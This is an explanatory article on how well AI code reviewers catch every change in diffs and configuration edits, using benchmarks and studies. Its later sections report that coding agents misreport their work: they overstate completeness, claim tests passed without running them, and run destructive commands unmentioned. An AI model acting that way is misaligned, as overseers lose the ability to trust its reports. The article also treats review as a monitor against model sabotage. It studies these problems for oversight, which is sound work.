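# How reliably AI reviewers catch every change in code diffs and configuration edits

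## What a diff is, and four meanings of catching a change

In code review, a second reader checks a change to software before it takes effect. The reader looks for mistakes, security holes and departures from what the author set out to do. For most of the history of code review, author and reader were both programmers. Now a language model, the kind of AI system behind Claude and ChatGPT, often fills one or both roles. An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a proposed edit and reports the problems in it. It may work alone or as an agent with tools, which may let it open files and run programs.

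Anyone who hands review over to a model will want to know whether it catches every change. That is hard to answer because "catching" a change can mean several things, and a reviewer can succeed at one while failing at another. A small example shows the differences.

### An example diff

A reviewer seldom reads a whole program. It usually starts from a diff, a line-by-line list of what a new version of a file adds and removes. Suppose an online shop loses sales because the bank is sometimes slow to answer. An AI agent proposes that the shop should try each payment up to three times, and its edit touches three files:

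```diff
--- a/charge.py
+++ b/charge.py
@@ -10,4 +10,7 @@
 def charge(card, amount):
-    if amount <= 0:
-        raise ValueError("amount must be positive")
-    return gateway.send(card, amount)
+    for attempt in range(3):
+        try:
+            return gateway.send(card, amount)
+        except Timeout:
+            log("no reply, trying again")
+    raise PaymentFailed()

--- a/test_charge.py
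+++ b/test_charge.py
@@ -9,1 +9,4 @@
     assert charge(CARD, 50).ok
+def test_charge_retries():
+    gateway.drop_replies(1)
+    assert charge(CARD, 20).ok

--- a/production.yaml
+++ b/production.yaml
@@ -3,3 +3,3 @@
 gateway:
-  timeout_seconds: 30
+  timeout_seconds: 3
   currency: EUR
```

A minus sign marks a line that exists only in the old version, and a plus sign marks a line that exists only in the new one. Lines with neither sign are unchanged and shown for context. The format has no sign for an altered line, so the timeout's change from 30 seconds to 3 appears as one removal and one addition. Each block under an "@@" line is a hunk, which is one contiguous run of changed lines with a few unchanged lines around it. The numbers in the "@@" line give the hunk's position and length, so "-10,4 +10,7" means that four lines starting at line 10 of the old file have become seven in the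 new one. This diff has three hunks and fourteen changed lines, ten added and four removed.

The agent would normally submit all three files together as a pull request, a set of edits with a title and a description that someone reviews before merging it into the shared code. The title here might be "Retry payments when the bank is slow". The last hunk is a configuration edit. It changes what the software does without changing program code, as do edits to permissions, deployment files or the list of outside packages a program depends on.

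The edit contains two faults. It removes the check that refused zero or negative charges, though nothing in the title suggests that anyone meant to drop it. The shorter timeout, combined with the retries, could also make a customer pay three times. If the bank takes five seconds to answer, the shop stops waiting after three and sends the payment again, and the bank may carry out every request it receives. The new test still passes because it only simulates one lost reply and checks that a later attempt succeeds.

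### Who relies on AI reviewers

The large AI laboratories say that AI now writes most of their code, and some have also given it much of the reviewing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the lines the company merged as of May 2026, and that an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, calls Claude the "primary creator and reviewer" in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, and says the company reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code and has people check a sample of the automated approvals. OpenAI's president also puts AI's share of the code at roughly 80% (The Next Web, *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*, 2026). Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes an OpenAI product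 of about a million lines in which agents wrote everything, including the configuration, and people may review pull requests but do not have to. Google's figure for new code is 75% (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated*, 2026), though human developers then review that code (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code*). All three companies sell coding models, and a share of lines doesn't show which lines matter, so I would not rely heavily on the exact percentages.

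The same pressure exists outside the laboratories. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents raised productivity at writing code, but reviews then took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of updates back for revision, which limited the gain in finished software. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait for a first review across the company's internal projects was often hours. Many organisations have responded by letting agents check their own work. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 14% said they had clear, consistently applied standards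 for reviewing AI-written code. A vendor of AI review sponsored the survey, so these figures are rough indications at best.

Plans for supervising AI agents also rely on reviewing diffs. An agent can work for hours, longer than anyone will watch it, but a diff collects its proposed edits in one place before they take effect. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automated reviewer reads every pull request inside OpenAI. It argues that developers cannot assume code-writing systems are trustworthy, and it treats review as an "output monitor", one layer of defence alongside others such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists a similar safeguard against harmful actions by its own models, a Claude model that checks proposed code changes for common errors, obvious security vulnerabilities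 and mismatches between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. This monitor mainly covers infrastructure code, because research code reaches the main codebase less consistently. If a reviewer misses a problem, it may let through an ordinary bug or deliberate sabotage.

### Shown, noticed, understood, reported

A change is *shown* if the changed line is in the text that the reviewer receives or in a file that it opens. Suppose the shop's review tool forwards program files but leaves out settings files. The reviewer then gets twelve of the fourteen changed lines, a coverage of 86%, and cannot object to a timeout it never received. Lopopolo writes that whatever an agent cannot access while it runs "effectively doesn't exist" for it.

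A change is *noticed* if the reviewer would include it when asked what the edit changed. A reviewer given all fourteen lines might answer that the edit adds retries, adds a test for them and shortens a timeout. That answer is accurate but omits the removal of the check on the amount, so the reviewer would have missed a change despite complete coverage.

A change is *understood* only if the model can say how it affects the software's behaviour. A reviewer could correctly state that the timeout fell from 30 seconds to 3, approve of the quicker response, and never connect it with the loop two files up. To do so, it would need to know that `gateway.send` takes its waiting time from `production.yaml`, and the code that establishes this is not in the diff. Trębacz and colleagues found this kind of gap in most earlier attempts at automated review, which gave the model the diff and perhaps a little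 surrounding text. This was fast but often missed how a change interacted with the rest of the code. When they let GPT-5 open the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Even a very small change can be hard to understand. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have broken the service's authentication. The AI reviewer flagged it as critical, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone.

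Finally, a change is *reported* if the reviewer tells somebody about it. Imagine that the model does work out the triple payment, but cannot tell whether the bank discards duplicate requests. Its instructions ask for serious and certain problems only, so it posts nothing. This need not be a malfunction. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall (the share of known faults that a reviewer reports) to keep developers' trust, on the view that people bypass a noisy tool. They want findings that score well on this sum:

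P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the model gives its suspicion a 30% chance of being right, a true finding saves 100 minutes of work, checking it takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 50. The expected saving from commenting is 30 − 10 − 35 = −15 minutes, so staying silent looks better. If a true finding saves 300 minutes, the expected saving is +45 and the model should comment. Whether the shop hears about the problem therefore depends on how well the model estimates the harm from angry customers, which the diff doesn't show.

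In all four cases the author may see the same thing, a review with no comment on the fault. But the remedies differ: sending the missing file, getting the model to account for every line, giving it more of the codebase, or lowering its threshold for commenting. This is also why a score on one step is a poor guide to another. A model can receive the whole diff and notice very little of it. It can also list every altered line but may not understand what any of them do. A weak model with a low threshold can report more faults than a strong one told to comment only when certain. A comment doesn't prove understanding either, since a model can write "timeout reduced from 30 to 3, please confirm" without grasping the danger.

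Losses also compound across the four steps. If each step kept nine in ten of the changes that reached it, only about 66% would remain after all four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

Researchers mostly measure the end of this chain. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 papers on code review in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*. Of the 60 datasets from before language models became dominant in the field, 16 tested the understanding of a change as a separate task. Of the 31 datasets since then, one does, while 22 test some part of the review itself, such as writing comments. Khan and colleagues point out that broader tasks still test understanding implicitly, and that at least one benchmark, CodeReviewQA, breaks a reviewer's reasoning into smaller parts. But when a test scores only the final comments, a low score does not show at which step the reviewer missed the changes.

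### Recall, precision and the other measures

In a hypothetical set of 50 edits, 10 contain one fault each and 40 are sound. A reviewer makes 8 reports. Six correctly identify six different faults, and the other two flag two different sound edits.

| Measure | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of the known faults that the reviewer reports | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| Miss rate | one minus recall | 4 of 10 = 40% |
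| Precision | share of the reviewer's reports that are correct | 6 of 8 = 75% |
| False alarm rate | share of the sound edits that the reviewer flags | 2 of 40 = 5% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35 = 0.67 |

Recall is the relevant measure of whether a reviewer catches every fault. F1 can obscure it, because a reviewer with 60% precision and 75% recall would get the same F1 of 0.67 while missing far fewer faults. If the task is to list everything an edit altered, recall refers to the share of changes found instead of the share of faults. The two figures are not interchangeable, because most changes are not faults.

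Precision depends on how common faults are. If the ten faulty edits were among 1,000 edits instead of 50, a reviewer with the same 60% recall and 5% false alarm rate would still make six correct reports, but it would also make about 50 false ones, and its precision would fall from 75% to about 11%. Precision measured on a test set with many faults may therefore overstate the reviewer's precision in everyday use, where most code is sound.

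A recall figure is only as accurate as the list of known faults behind it. In the invented example, the list is complete because the faults were invented too. Real projects have no complete list, so they have to use a substitute. *The Verification Stack* (2026), by OpenHands, a company that makes coding agents, measures recall as the share of adopted suggestions that came from its review bot. This measure leaves out any fault that neither the bot nor a human raised, so a team could score 100% and still ship that fault.

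Published figures often cover only one measure. Anthropic reports that engineers mark less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. This suggests high precision, provided the engineers mark the bad findings they see, but it doesn't measure recall. The closest figure for recall comes from Anthropic's look back at the bugs that had caused earlier incidents on claude.ai. The company estimates that automated review would have stopped about one in three of them. Those bugs had all passed the checks in place at the time, so they were probably harder to spot than most.

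## Whether a model reads every line it is shown

A conventional program can list every textual difference between two versions of a file. It finds the longest series of lines that occurs in both versions in the same order, then marks all other old lines as removed and all other new lines as added. *What a Diff Makes* (Rosenfeld, Kerr and Lundin, 2025) illustrates this with letters, where the longest series common to "dolphin" and "penguin" is "pin". Every line of both files falls into one of these groups, so the old file and the diff together always give the new file exactly. But the program compares text, not meaning. In the shop's edit, the line that sends the payment appears as one removal and one addition only because the retry loop indents it further.

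An AI reviewer can therefore start from a complete list of changes, if the review tool passes on the whole list. The model is much less certain to take in every item.

### Rebuilding a file from its diff

The most direct test comes from JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,000 real single-file edits from open-source projects, 200 in each of five programming languages. Half of the edits have one hunk and half have several. About 40% change at most 7 lines, another 40% change 8 to 24, and the rest change more.

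The benchmark treats an edit as a subtraction, new code − old code = diff. It gives the model two of the three terms and asks for the third:

- **Apply:** the model gets the old code and the diff, and writes the new code.
- **Anti-apply:** the model gets the new code and the diff, and restores the old code.
- **Diff generation:** the model gets both versions and writes the diff.

For the first two tasks, the main score is exact match, the share of files that the model reproduces without a single wrong character, ignoring blank lines. Glukhov and colleagues ran each task with a plain prompt and with a prompt that also explained the diff format.

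| Model | Apply, plain prompt | Apply, format explained | Anti-apply, plain prompt | Anti-apply, format explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

An exact match of 0.96 means that Claude 4 Sonnet got about 40 of the 1,000 files wrong. That is a low error rate for a language model, but these were small jobs that a conventional program does without error. If a typical edit changes ten lines and each line has the same independent chance of going wrong, a score of 0.96 implies an error in about 0.4% of lines. The model would then get through 100 changed lines without error about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰), and through 500 lines about 13% of the time (0.96⁵⁰). These assumptions are crude,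 since errors probably cluster and some fall in unchanged lines that the model also had to copy. But a high score on small edits is weak evidence that a model will handle every line of a large one correctly. Whether bugs also become harder to find as a diff grows is a separate question with its own evidence.

Many of the failures do not look like unread lines, however. GPT-4.1 dropped to 0.81 mostly because it answered with a diff instead of code on more than 10% of the files. It got those same files right with the plain prompt. A second score, line overlap, suggests that something similar happened elsewhere. It divides the number of distinct lines that the answer shares with the correct file by the number that appear in either. A perfect answer has an overlap of 1, so the average reveals how bad the failed answers were. On anti-apply with the plain prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet's average overlap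 was 0.90:

0.90 = 0.87 × 1 + 0.13 × (overlap of the failed answers)

The failed answers therefore had an overlap of only about 0.23. An answer that missed one deletion would still share nearly every line with the correct file, so Claude's weaker score at restoring old code probably reflects answers of the wrong kind more than missed deletions. The overlap for GPT-4o's failures on apply with the plain prompt works out at about 0.82, which is closer to what a few wrong lines would produce.

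Diff generation was harder. With the format explained, Claude 4 Sonnet's diffs produced exactly the right file for 85% of edits and GPT-4.1's for 76%. Without the explanation, GPT-4.1's rate fell to 34%, because it wrote more than half of its diffs in another format that OpenAI had trained it to use. When scored line by line, both models' diffs written with the explanation had F1 scores of 0.95 or 0.96 for the added and removed lines. Different diffs can correctly describe the same edit, so some of the shortfall from a perfect score may not be error. A team that needs a complete list of changes has no reason to ask a model for one, because a program can supply it.

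How a tool presents an edit also affects how well a model reads it. When Glukhov and colleagues showed the models each edit as a passage to find and its replacement, instead of as lines with plus and minus signs, GPT-4o's score on apply rose from 0.86 to 0.94, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's on anti-apply rose from 0.34 to 0.85. The 0.34 is odd, because Gemini had scored 0.81 with a prompt that explained the ordinary format but gave no worked example. Rosenfeld and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect when they showed OpenAI models five short functions with a rewritten version of each and asked how many of the rewrites contained an error. One GPT-4 preview model did significantly worse when it saw the rewrites as a diff instead of as full code, while GPT-4o did about equally well either way.

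All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Glukhov and colleagues ran theirs in a single pass without step-by-step reasoning. There appears to be no published rerun of Diff-XYZ on 2026 models. Those newer models would probably do better, since scores on the apply task rose with size within one family of open models, from 0.00 for the smallest to 0.85 for the largest. Only 2.2% of the benchmark's edits are pure deletions, so it is a poor test of whether models notice removed text, which AbsenceBench was built to measure.

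The larger limitation is that a model that skips a hunk will rebuild the file visibly wrong, but it can still write a plausible review. Glukhov and colleagues call their tasks simplified proxies and leave the link to code review for future work. Diff-XYZ is good evidence that strong models *can* read nearly every line of a small diff, but not that they do so during a review.

### Lines that never reach the model

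The makers of review tools document several reasons why a changed line may never reach the model, starting with size.

Qodex, a code review service, cuts diffs off at 200 KB, so it would cover roughly half of a 400 KB diff at best. LazyLLM, a toolkit for building AI applications, has a reviewer that stops at 120,000 characters by default, or about 3,000 lines of 40 characters each. It cuts between files and adds a warning that lists the files it skipped. For large pull requests, it also runs a further verification step on at most 10 files instead of the usual 20.

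Other products have no fixed limit. GitHub (2026) announced in August that its Copilot reviewer would drop its limits of 300 files and 20,000 lines per pull request. According to Harness' *Limits and quotas*, the company's reviewer accepts a pull request of any size, but a very large one can still fail at the model or somewhere in the pipeline. The user then sees an error on one of the review criteria instead of a clear message about size. A tool without a size limit will accept a large edit but isn't guaranteed to read every line, particularly when the reviewer is an agent that chooses which files to open.

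Some tools also leave out whole types of file. The help page *Files excluded from GitHub Copilot code review*, in an undated copy on an unofficial site, lists dependency management files, logs, SVG images, and files in folders that projects usually reserve for third-party or generated code. Its examples include `package-lock.json`, which records the exact versions of the outside packages that a JavaScript project installs, and settings files such as `next.config.js`. Leaving such files out is sensible because many are long and machine-written, but it means that a Copilot review without comments is no evidence that the configuration edits in them are sound.

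Customers can narrow the coverage further. GitHub lets organisations exclude content from Copilot, and those exclusions also apply to code reviews on its website. Anthropic lets a team use a file called `REVIEW.md` to list what Claude's reviewer should skip. A team can have good reasons for such exclusions but forget about them, and a year later somebody may take a clean review to mean that the model looked at everything.

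Coverage is easy to check because a program can compare the files in the diff with the files the tool sent or the agent opened, without anyone having to judge whether the model understood them.

### Summaries that leave changes out

Coding agents usually describe their own edits in a pull request description or in the message attached to each commit (a saved set of changes). These summaries are worth checking for omissions, although doing so tests the model as an author rather than a reviewer. They also affect the review, because reviewers often learn from them what an edit is supposed to do.

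Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents and flagged 1.7% as badly mismatched with their descriptions. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers also classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. The most common fault was claiming a change that the agent had not made (45.4%). Another 22.0% left out significant changes. This share was higher for some agents, such as Cursor (52.8%), and for refactoring (40.5%), which is meant to reorganise code without changing what it does.

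The 1.7% figure is a poor estimate of how often descriptions are incomplete. It comes from a formula that checks whether the description is long enough for the amount of code changed, whether the edit touches the types of file the description mentions, and whether the wording fits the type of task. The formula caught only 55% of the mismatches that people judged to be clear, and the researchers counted partial mismatches as matches when they set it up. A description of the shop's edit that mentioned the retries and the new test, but not the dropped check on the amount, would probably pass.

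Two other studies of the same collection of pull requests found that agents describe their work about as well as people do. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by humans, using models that score how similar two texts are in meaning. The agents' descriptions were slightly closer to their diffs (0.83 against 0.78 on one measure). In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) found that agents scored higher than humans on commit messages (0.72 against 0.68) but slightly lower on descriptions of whole pull requests (0.86 against 0.88). They suggest that agents struggle to combine several commits into one account. That fits the worry about completeness, but the gap is small and neither study measured omissions. A summary can score well on similarity if it covers the main subject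 of an edit but leaves out an important line.

Models also make false statements about the changes they describe. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, read 268 commit messages from each of three small models and found errors, such as contradictions of the diff, in 14% to 22% of them. One message described a fix for version 3 of a protocol when the code added support for versions below 3. The largest of these models had 8 billion parameters, so the rates are a poor guide to the systems companies use now.

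More recent agents still misreport their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of cases, where the agent had backed down after a user challenged a claim, the most common type of misreport was overstated completeness. One agent said it had made all the changes for a task about dropdown menus, although two of the page's controls still used plain text boxes. The 37% covers claims about tests and causes as well as edits, so it doesn't measure how often agents misdescribe diffs.

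Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, came closer to measuring omissions by comparing agents' final messages with their command logs. The study counted runs in which an agent claimed that tests had passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2 of 18, while most of the 14 set-ups never did. These are too few runs to rank the agents reliably, but the results suggest that such omissions are not inevitable.

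### Whether a model notices an incomplete summary

If summaries can be incomplete, a reviewer needs to notice when one is. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite accurate commit messages so that they no longer matched their diffs. In 176 of the final test cases, the new message left out a significant change. Six open models then judged whether each message and diff were consistent. With a plain prompt, the share of these omissions that they caught ranged from 26% for Llama 3.1 8B to 85% for Kimi K2. (These figures come from the paper's breakdown by type of error. Its headline recall of 85.95% does not fit that breakdown, apparently because the paper swapped its columns for recall and specificity.)

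Even the best model missed about one omission in seven, though the average diff was only 36 lines long. Asking Kimi K2 to work through the comparison in steps raised its result to 90%. Adding 20 lines of surrounding code to each change lowered the result for four of the six models, perhaps because the changed lines were then a smaller part of the text.

The three strongest models were better at spotting a change invented in the message than one omitted from it. Kimi K2 caught 94% of the messages that described a change the diff did not contain, and gpt-oss-20b caught 96%, compared with 81% of the omissions. This makes sense, because an invented change gives the reviewer something specific to look for. To find an omission, the reviewer has to check whether the message mentions each change in the diff.

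The instructions make a large difference for newer models too. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agents' reports and the records of what the agents had done, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It caught 60% of them. They then used the same model in a detector that picks out each checkable claim, compares it with the record and returns a verdict with evidence. The detector caught 87%, and a larger share of the claims it flagged were unfaithful (91% against 79%). These catch rates are for false claims, which appear in the report. An omitted change isn't in the report, so a check that starts from the report's claims could miss it. To catch omissions, the check would have to start from the diff and go through its changes one at a time.

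## Deleted lines and missing code

An edit can leave things out, just as a summary can. How hard an omission is to notice depends on where the missing text can still be found. The shop's payment edit illustrates three situations.

In a *marked deletion*, the diff includes the deleted text, so the two lines that check the amount still appear, each with a minus sign in front. In an *unmarked deletion*, the reviewer has to compare two texts. If the review tool sent the old and new versions of `charge.py` in full, without a diff, the check would appear only in the old one, and nothing would mark the difference. *Missing code* is code that the edit needed but the agent never wrote. For example, to retry payments safely, the shop could attach an identifier to each payment so that the bank can recognise a repeat. Neither version of the file contains that code, so comparing them won't reveal that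 it is missing.

### Finding a deletion by comparing two texts

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of unmarked deletions. Fourteen language models received an original text and a copy with about 10% of its lines omitted at random, and had to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and diffs from real pull requests in 20 busy GitHub projects. Each diff had 10 to 200 added or removed lines, and only those lines could be omitted from the copy. A correct answer had to reproduce the missing line exactly.

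The table gives F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for some of the models. The last column comes from a follow-up experiment in which a visible marker replaced each deleted line.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests | Pull requests, gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | – |
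| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2 | 45.0 | 31.3 | 46.8 |

The best F1 score on pull requests was 40.0, for a job that a simple program does perfectly. A model could get that score by finding every deleted line but also listing three wrong lines for each right one, so the score doesn't mean that the model missed 60% of the deletions.

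Fu and colleagues also tested three of the models on finding inserted lines. All three scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on pull requests. But the inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, so they would stand out in a diff even to a reader who never looked at the original, whereas the removed lines were ordinary code. Inserting plausible code would have made the comparison fairer, so the gap between 86 and 40 probably overstates how much harder deletions are to find than additions.

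In another experiment, Fu and colleagues varied the share of lines removed from 0 to 50%. The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, most clearly with poems and numbers. The researchers suggest that removing many lines creates long runs that a model can copy out in one go, while scattered single lines make it stop and restart repeatedly. Part of the effect may also come from how the score is calculated. A model that finds every missing line but always adds five wrong ones scores 95 when 50 lines are missing and only 67 when 5 are. Whatever the cause, the result is a concern for code review, where one dropped line can matter a great deal.

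Reasoning before answering raised scores on pull requests slightly, from 35.7 to 40.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 26.2 to 30.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reasoning was typically several times as long as the document, so Fu and colleagues suspected that the models were writing the text out again to find the gaps.

There appear to be no published scores for the leading models of 2026. AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original models in June 2026. The closest substitute is a rerun in *Croissant Tasks* (2026) with Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model. That paper proposes a standard format for describing benchmarks and tests it by having a coding agent rebuild several of them. Claude 4 Sonnet scored about 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers, but on pull requests it scored 23.4 with one implementation of the test and 44.7 with another.

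So at least one model had almost solved two of the three tasks, while the pull request score changed by nearly a factor of two depending on how the test was built. The original pull request results are also odd. All 14 models scored between 17 and 40, and GPT-4o almost matched the best model despite doing about half as well on poems and numbers. This suggests that the pull request scores partly measure something other than noticing missing lines. A model might, for example, confuse lines that the diff marks as removed with the lines the researchers took out. I would therefore not treat 40.0 as an estimate of how well current models find deleted code.

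### The attention hypothesis

Fu and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer (the design behind most current language models) draw on other parts of a text. At each position, the model computes a query, which is a list of numbers representing the information useful at that point. It compares the query with a key, another list of numbers, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it can draw on. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight that token *j* receives is:

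weight(*j*) = exp(*q* · *kⱼ*) ÷ Σᵢ exp(*q* · *kᵢ*)

Here *q* is the query, *kⱼ* is the key of token *j*, and the sum runs over all the available tokens. The weights always add up to 1. An inserted line can receive weight because its tokens have keys, but a deleted line leaves no tokens in the edited copy, so the model has nothing to attend to at the gap.

Fu and colleagues tested this idea by marking each gap. A "missing line" label raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on pull requests from 35.7 to 64.9, and even a row of ten underscores raised it to 61.3.

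The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because a marker gives attention a target and also shows how many lines are missing and where. The model no longer has to search for them, which would help a human proofreader too. Moreover, the deleted line is still in the prompt, as part of the original copy. A model could look for each original line in the edited copy and report any it can't find.

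There is also evidence that attention can register an absence. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes features, meaning patterns of activity inside a model, that are active only when a certain word does not appear. In one example, a feature stays active unless the word "twitter" appears and draws attention away from another word. This happens because attention weights add up to 1, so any weight one word gains is lost by the others. Detecting a missing word this way is much simpler than comparing two files, but such features rule out the strongest version of the hypothesis, that attention cannot represent absence at all.

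Training probably matters too. In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) point out that finding deletions takes only one pass through two copies in the same order, so the number of comparisons grows no faster than the length of the text. They trained a small model separately on each of 22 tasks. On short texts, it averaged 0.91 across the 12 simpler tasks, which included one based on AbsenceBench, but that average is only weak evidence about any single task. Claude 4 Sonnet's near-perfect scores on poems and numbers are stronger evidence that the difficulty is not a fixed limit of the architecture, assuming the model uses attention much as its predecessor did.

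Fu and colleagues call their explanation an initial hypothesis and say that the lack of anything to attend to is "at least one aspect of this problem".

### What the minus sign changes

AbsenceBench's pull request task tests whether a model can compare two copies of a diff and find lines removed without trace from the second. The missing lines may be ones that the pull request added or ones that it deleted. An ordinary review involves only one diff, which still contains every deleted line, so the task doesn't show that AI reviewers overlook deleted lines in diffs.

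A minus sign in a diff is more useful than the marker because the diff also includes the deleted text. The marker shows only that something is gone, so the model must still find the missing text in the original. High scores on Diff-XYZ for restoring old code from a diff suggest that strong models can read deleted lines, although few of its edits were pure deletions.

For a marked deletion, then, understanding the change is likely to be harder than noticing it. A reviewer may read both lines of the deleted check on the amount and assume their removal was part of the cleanup around the retry loop. To object, it has to work out what the check was for and whether any other code now rejects a negative charge. None of the studies in this section measures how often AI reviewers do that for marked deletions.

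Ordinary refactoring can make a marked deletion as hard to notice as an unmarked one. Suppose the agent had moved `charge` into a new file and dropped the check along the way. The diff would show the whole old function as removed and the whole new function as added, perhaps hundreds of lines apart. Every line would have its plus or minus sign, but the reviewer would have to compare the two blocks to learn that the check was gone. AbsenceBench is more relevant here, as it is when a model merges two people's edits to the same file or a reviewer has to confirm that an agent's rewrite of a file lost nothing. In each case, a program can do much of the comparison and give the result to the model.

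### Code that nobody wrote

No program can list missing code by comparing versions. The reviewer needs some idea of what the edit should contain, whether from the task description, the rest of the codebase or general knowledge of programming.

Missing code seems to be a common fault in agents' work. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve issues from ten open-source Python projects. The issues came from SWE-bench, a benchmark that judges each solution with tests the agent never sees. Of the 101 attempts that failed these tests, 76 left out required behaviour, such as a branch or a check. Another 16 changed no code, and 9 broke something that had worked before.

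That last category is broad. In one example, the task was to make Django, a web framework, reject anything other than true or false in a certain kind of database query. The agent added a check and a test for it. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the check still accepted 1. Some reviewers would call this a faulty line of code rather than a missing one.

Guo and colleagues then asked older or smaller models to accept or reject the agent's patches (its proposed edits), or to answer that they were uncertain. On a development set with nine omissions, Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine when it was given only the patch, and GPT-4.1 caught 27%. Both rejected almost no sound patches, but only because they accepted nearly everything. Reviewers still missed omissions when given the agent's full working record, and Qwen 2.5 32B caught 17% of them. These models accepted incomplete patches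 because nothing in the patches was visibly wrong. The strongest reviewer dates from 2025, so current models may well do better.

Missing items are also hard to find in much simpler material. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models on answer keys, which are lists of every acceptable answer to a question. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters caught 71% to 86% of the wrong answers the researchers had added but only 10% to 15% of the right answers they had removed. These models proposed about one addition per list even when the list was complete, so the low rate was not due to reluctance to suggest additions. A larger model found more of the missing answers, but mainly because it proposed more additions of every kind.

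### Listing what should be there

The most detailed study of a remedy comes from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined AI systems that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's notes. A second model often checks the draft against the transcript. This resembles code review in that one model checks another's work against a record of what it should contain, but the figures below are not direct evidence about code.

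Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a sound note and a copy with one planted fault. In 298 pairs the fault was a missing fact, such as an allergy, and in the other 202 it was something added or altered. They then measured paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the checker gives the faulty note the lower score, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.50.

Eight versions of a checker each read the whole note and gave one overall judgement. Their paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Telling the checker to check that notes were complete, asking it eight times and having a program search for a better prompt did not make it usable. Some versions flagged more of the faulty notes, but they also flagged many more sound ones.

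Humans may not have the same weakness. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught a quarter to a third of omissions and about the same share of other errors. The comparison is loose because the task was different.

Replacing the open question "is anything missing?" with many narrow ones helped. One model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a checker then decides whether the note contains each fact. On a held-out set of pairs, this raised paired discrimination on omissions to 0.786. The best of the eight ordinary versions scored between 0.531 and 0.649 on the same pairs.

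Most of the benefit came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact rather than from the list alone. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary checker a similar list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination rose only from 0.570 to 0.634, about 30% of the gain from 0.570 to 0.786. Letting the ordinary checker reason without a list raised discrimination to 0.670.

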